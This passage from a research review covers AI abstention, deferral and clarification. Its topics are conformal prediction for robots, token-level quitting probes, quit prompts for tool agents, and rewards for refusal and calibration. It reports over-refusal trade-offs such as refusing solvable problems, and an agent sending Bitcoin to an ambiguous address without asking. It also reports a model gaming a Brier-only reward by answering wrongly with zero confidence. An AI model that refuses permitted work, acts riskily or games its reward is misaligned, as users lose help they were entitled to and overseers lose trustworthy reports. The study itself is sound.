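KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023) mainly addresses the first kind of doubt. It uses split conformal prediction to discard unlikely plans and asks a person for help when more than one remains. In a multi-step task, it scores a sequence by the lowest probability that the language model gives to the correct option at any step. If those probabilities are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 0.3. A threshold that admits 0.3 keeps the correct option at all three steps, so the guarantee covers the entire plan.

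In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which appeared in the model's prompt. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials. It asked for help on 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Without help, it completed 38%.

Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only if the calibration scenarios come from the same distribution as the deployment scenarios. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting them in the user's own home. Labelling 400 scenarios took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. They also assume that the robot can carry out the chosen plan and that the model's text input describes every relevant object. If an object detector misses the plastic bowl on a counter, the text may mention only the metal one. The model could then be confident only in the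 plan to put the metal bowl in the microwave, and the robot wouldn't ask for help.

Recalibration can make up for a weaker model, but the agent then asks more questions. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E over A and B, the method still reached its target success rate but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the original model.

### Stopping partway through an answer

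A language model may also go wrong hundreds of words into its reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) treat generating text as a Markov decision process. The state is the question and the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). An extra action, the abstention token ⊥, ends the answer and triggers a fallback, such as a refusal or a handover to a person. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value r⊥ for abstaining.

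Let V be the probability that the final answer will be right if the model keeps writing. The rule is to abstain as soon as

V < r⊥.

This applies Chow's rule at every token, with r⊥ = 1 − c. If r⊥ is 0.3 and an algebra mistake lowers a model's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1, the model should stop, which raises its expected reward from 0.1 to 0.3.

With the true V, the rule never does worse than always answering, because it only replaces continuations worth less than r⊥. It also never does worse than applying the same test once, before the model starts writing. But it can stop too soon. Suppose the model has a 25% chance of success, and its next few lines will either raise that to 50% or reduce it to zero, with equal probability. The rule stops at once and earns 0.3. Writing those lines before deciding would earn 0.5 half the time and 0.3 otherwise, or 0.4 on average. The sequential deferral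 rule described earlier avoids this error because it includes the value of later chances to defer, whereas V is the value of continuing without ever stopping.

Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal when the model is optimal and training no longer keeps it close to a reference model. This result has limited practical value because such a model would already answer every solvable problem correctly.

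To estimate V, they let the model answer many questions and check each final answer. Then, without changing the model's weights, they train a probe, a small neural network that predicts from the model's internal activations at each token whether the final answer will be right. Each token is labeled 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If three in ten answers that pass through similar states are right, the training loss is lowest when the probe outputs 0.3.

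The table shows accuracy on the answers that remained when each method abstained on 90% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems:

| Model | No abstention | Best check before writing | Best check after 100 tokens | Check at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Phi-3-mini would answer about 100 of 1,000 problems and get 64 right, compared with 160 if it answered them all. Abstaining this often is worthwhile only if each of the 900 fallbacks is worth more than about 0.11 of a correct answer (96/900). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both models' accuracy rose from 87% to 88% without abstention to 92% when they abstained on one problem in ten.

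Davidov and colleagues also tested the probe across the two datasets without retraining it. In both directions it outperformed all the other methods, including those trained on the target dataset. The probe had therefore learned something more general than the surface features of one problem set, but the shift was mild, from one kind of maths problem to another. Even if the ranking is good, a threshold chosen on school problems might make the model abstain far too often or too rarely on competition problems.

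Since r⊥ is fixed, the method treats the fallback as equally useful for every question. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting r⊥ vary with the state. If it equalled the expert's chance of success minus a penalty for asking for help, the rule would account for the expert as well as the model.

### Telling an agent that it may quit

An agent that uses tools can mistakenly move money or unlock a door, which is more serious than wasting computation on a wrong maths answer. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether agents would quit before doing harm. They ran 12 language models through 144 scenarios in ToolEmu, a simulated environment in which another language model generates the tools' responses. The 36 sets of tools include ones for banking, medical records and smart locks, and every scenario contains an instruction that leaves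 out something important.

Each agent received one of three prompts. The baseline didn't mention quitting. The "simple quit" prompt allowed the agent to stop at any time. The "specified quit" prompt required it to stop if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, unless it could gather that information through safe actions.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the baseline prompt, the agent picked the first. With the simple prompt, it recognised the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. With the specified prompt, it stopped and asked which address to use.

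A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The simple prompt raised safety by an average of 0.17, and the specified prompt raised it by 0.40, with an average loss of 0.03 in helpfulness. That small loss combines a fall of about 0.10 among the six proprietary models with a rise of 0.04 among the six open-weight ones. The table gives results for five of the models, with the baseline score first and the specified prompt's score second:

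| Model | Quit rate | Safety | Helpfulness | Safety if it quit at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 1.93 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.45 |

The last column gives a calculated safety score for an agent that quits the same share of scenarios at random, before using any tool, and otherwise gets its baseline score. Under the scoring rules, quitting that early should earn 3 for safety, so the calculation for Claude 4 Sonnet is 0.722 × 3 + 0.278 × 1.008, or about 2.45. Only three of the 12 models, including GPT-5, beat their calculated scores. The comparison is somewhat harsh because real agents usually investigate before quitting and may take risks while doing so.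 Still, the safety scores alone can't show that the agents quit in the right scenarios.

The helpfulness scores are better evidence. Bonagiri and colleagues infer from the small losses in helpfulness that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. But the baseline scores were only around 1 for most models, so they had little room to fall. A well-explained refusal may also earn some credit, because the scoring rules call for a clear explanation when an agent can't finish.

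These results come from a simulation, and the agents quit because they were prompted to, not because they had learned when quitting is the better choice. The scenarios test how agents handle missing information, not unfamiliar tools. Since every instruction is incomplete, the experiment can't measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon a task with complete instructions.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

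Training can work against such a prompt. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect on unanswerable maths problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the share that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused from 30% to 8%.

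Shi and colleagues then used a language model to remove or obscure key information in 10% of the training problems, and rewarded refusals to answer those problems. The refusal rate rose to 85%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. The training had little effect on a smaller maths model until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. In a manual check, about 87% of the altered problems were valid, so the training may sometimes have rewarded refusals to answer solvable problems.

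This method works when designers know which questions are unanswerable. If a question has an answer that the model may not know, they can instead put a price on mistakes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p should answer when p − λ(1 − p) is positive, which means when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

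When λ is 4, the threshold is 0.8, the same as under Chow's rule when c is 0.2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining also controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

A model may fail to learn even when the reward gives it the right incentive. Many of these methods sample several responses to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose three responses are wrong and one is "I don't know". With the ordinary reward, all four earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them. *TruthRL* (2025) gives wrong answers −1 and abstentions 0, so the group averages −0.75 and the abstention scores 0.75 above it. But *KARL* (2026) notes that learning still stops when all the responses earn the same reward. Its reward instead depends on what the model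 appears to know.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of training with a separate selector. They trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with four variants of reinforcement learning. For the selector, they trained another copy of the model to predict whether an answer was correct, and released only answers whose calibrated probability of being correct exceeded a threshold.

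Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector released answers to 31% of new questions from the same dataset, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The best reinforcement learning variant answered 28% and got 22% of those wrong. Differences among the four variants changed from one training run to the next, so the results don't show that any of the changes helped. The selector also had about four times as many training questions, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better in general.

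### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and attach a confidence, which leaves the threshold to whoever uses the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to do this with the reward

z − (q − z)²,

where q is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.40. In general, a model that reports its true chance p earns p², so it also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

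Both parts of the reward matter. With the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small model trained that way did this, with almost perfect calibration and zero accuracy on medium-difficulty questions. When the reward also counted correctness, its accuracy was 63%. A later extension, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

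### Rewarding useful questions

To clarify a request well, an agent must know when to ask and find a question that brings out the missing fact. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting wasn't enough for either. The models they prompted asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help.

Their training method, CIGAsk, has a separate reward for each skill. One depends on a label that marks the original query as ambiguous or clear. The other measures how much the user's reply raises the log-probability that a fixed reference model gives to the right answer. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the question is vague and the reply leaves the probability at 0.2, the gain is zero.

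Other methods define a useful question differently. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses a language model to judge the quality of each question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) requires the model to refuse an unanswerable problem, then name or ask for the missing information.

The timing matters more when the agent uses tools. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a tool call fails because a detail is missing, and the agent then asks the user a question. Asking after a failure suits a flight search, which the agent can repeat, but it wouldn't protect the Bitcoin owner, because a transfer to the wrong address goes through without an error. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instead has the agent report its uncertainty at every step, before it sees the result of its action.

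Ambiguity labels describe only the instruction, so they don't reflect changes in the environment. In the rent example, the instruction would still count as clear after the payment system switched to cents. Training on such labels could therefore teach an agent to go ahead when its old knowledge is wrong.

### Tests on unlike tasks

Damani and colleagues trained their model on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on six other datasets of trivia, science, maths and common sense. The table gives the AUROC of each model's confidence, for telling right answers from wrong ones, and its expected calibration error:

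| Training | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward gave the best results on the new datasets. The model's ranking was barely worse there than on the original data, but its calibration error rose from 3 to 21 percentage points, and it was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions. After training on maths instead, the ranking worsened too, with AUROC falling from 0.67 to 0.60.

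Terven and colleagues calibrated their selector on TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Its AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. At a threshold of 0.65, it was meant to release only answers with at least a 65% chance of being right. Of the answers it released, 84% were right on TriviaQA but only 54% on NQ-Open. Averaged over the two main thresholds, every method tested on NQ-Open, including all four kinds of reinforcement learning, scored worse than always saying "I don't know". Automatic grading had rejected some valid answers, and a partial human review brought the selector's score closer to zero, but not clearly above it.

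Shi and colleagues report a much larger success. After training on unanswerable maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training. But they tested answerable questions only in maths and closely related subjects. A model that refused almost every factual question would also score 99%, so the result needs a matching test on answerable factual questions.

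There is therefore little evidence on how language-model agents handle distribution shift. These transfer tests change the subject or difficulty of the questions and do not involve the agent's tools. A more direct test would keep the instruction clear but change how a tool works, for example by changing the unit in which a payment system reads amounts. It would measure how often the agent stops before a loss occurs, and how often it stops when nothing has changed. ToolEmu might be able to simulate this, since it already uses a language model to generate tool responses.
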